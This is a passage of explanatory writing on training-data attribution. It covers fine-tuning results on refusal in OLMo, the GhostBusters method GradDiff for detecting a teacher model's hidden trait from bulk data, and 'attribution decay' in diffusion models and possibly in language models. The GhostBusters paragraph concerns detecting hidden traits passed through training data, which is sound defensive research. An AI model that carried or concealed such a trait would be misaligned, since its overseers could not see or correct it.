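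Refusal was the exception. It did not increase at all when the model was trained on programming problems, and it returned when the researchers added the highest-ranked quarter of the documents to them. Fine-tuning apparently taught refusal through particular examples, which is why removing them worked. Fine-tuning also seemed to teach comments about feelings, but filtering did not remove them. Filtering worked somewhat better on these comments when the researchers started from a checkpoint saved before OLMo had learned from instructions. These were shortened training runs, so the pattern may differ in full fine-tuning.

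When a teacher's trait leaves only subtle signs across a dataset, a judge that reads one document at a time may have little evidence to use. *GhostBusters* (November 2026) addresses this problem with data from two teachers, one with a hidden trait and one without. It presents GradDiff, a method that identifies the trait without a prior description of it. This aim differs from ranking individual documents and suits cases where the evidence is visible only in bulk. The researchers can check the answer because they know which teacher wrote which data, but nobody has such an answer key for the traits of a commercial model.

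### Attribution decay in image models

A training example's influence may also become too small to trace simply because the dataset is large. In August 2026, Dai and Gifford reported that individual training images matter less to what an image model generates as its training set grows, an effect they call attribution decay (described in MIT's *When AI art has no author*, 2026). If the dataset is large enough, removing any single image, or every image by one artist, often leaves the generated picture unchanged.

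They studied diffusion models, which create a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. To avoid retraining the model each time they removed a training image, they used a technique introduced in Dai and Gifford's *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). The model is an ensemble of many smaller networks, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove a training image, they switch off every network trained on it and generate the picture again with the rest. For example, if ten networks were each trained on a separate tenth of the images, removing one image would leave nine networks to generate the picture.

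Unlike an influence function, this removes every trace of the image and involves no approximation. But the result is exact only for the ensemble, and a single network trained on all the data could depend on the image more or less than the ensemble does.

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford removed every training item in turn and measured the largest change:

counterfactual radius = largest distance between the original picture and any picture generated after one removal

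They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. The radius shrank as an inverse power of the number of images. If the power were one half, for instance, a hundred times as many images would make the radius ten times smaller. The pattern held whether they compared pixels or meaning, and whether they removed one image or a fixed share of the data. It also appeared in 1,282 models trained separately on small datasets, which is the best evidence that using ensembles did not cause the pattern.

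*'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) shows a picture from an ensemble trained on the work of 744 artists, along with the versions the ensemble would have produced without each artist's work. Dai says that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Yavuz also asks whether a model could still imitate David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* if its developers removed all of Hockney's work. Dai calls such cases speculative but says the model could if parodies or other traces of the painting remained.

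Gifford suggests that the results may bear on whether AI pictures are derivative works. The experiments support the narrower claim that no single item is necessary for the picture. If a hundred artists paint in the same style, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though removing all of them would make the style disappear. The picture then depends on the group although each artist's individual effect is zero, as with duplicate training examples. Removing artists one at a time therefore can't settle whether they deserve credit, because that depends on how to divide their joint effect.

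### Does the same happen with text?

Nobody has run this experiment on large language models, and MIT describes the question as still open for them. Some results for text look similar. For example, Grosse and colleagues found that adding one more copy of a passage to the training data rarely has much effect on an assistant's reply.

Other results suggest that decay will be uneven. The radius depends on the most important training item for a given output. For a common phrase or a general habit such as politeness, that item may hardly matter because thousands of others teach the same thing. For an obscure person's date of birth, the model may depend on one web page, even if the developer adds many pages about other subjects. The invented functions that Yu, Wang and colleagues taught with a single document each are similar.

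The measurement would also have to change. In an image, a small change in the model usually moves the pixels a little. A language model picks one token at a time, and a single different token can change the rest of the reply. Suppose removing a document gives each token a 0.1% chance of coming out differently. A reply of 500 tokens then has a 39% chance of changing somewhere, even if the document is unrelated to the reply's subject. Comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to the original reply would avoid this problem.

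An ensemble of language models would make exact removal possible, but it might exaggerate the decay. If only one of its networks was trained on the page with the date of birth, the other networks' predictions may outweigh that network's, and the ensemble may fail to give the date even with the page included. Removing the page would then change nothing, although an ordinary model trained on all the text might have learned the date from it.
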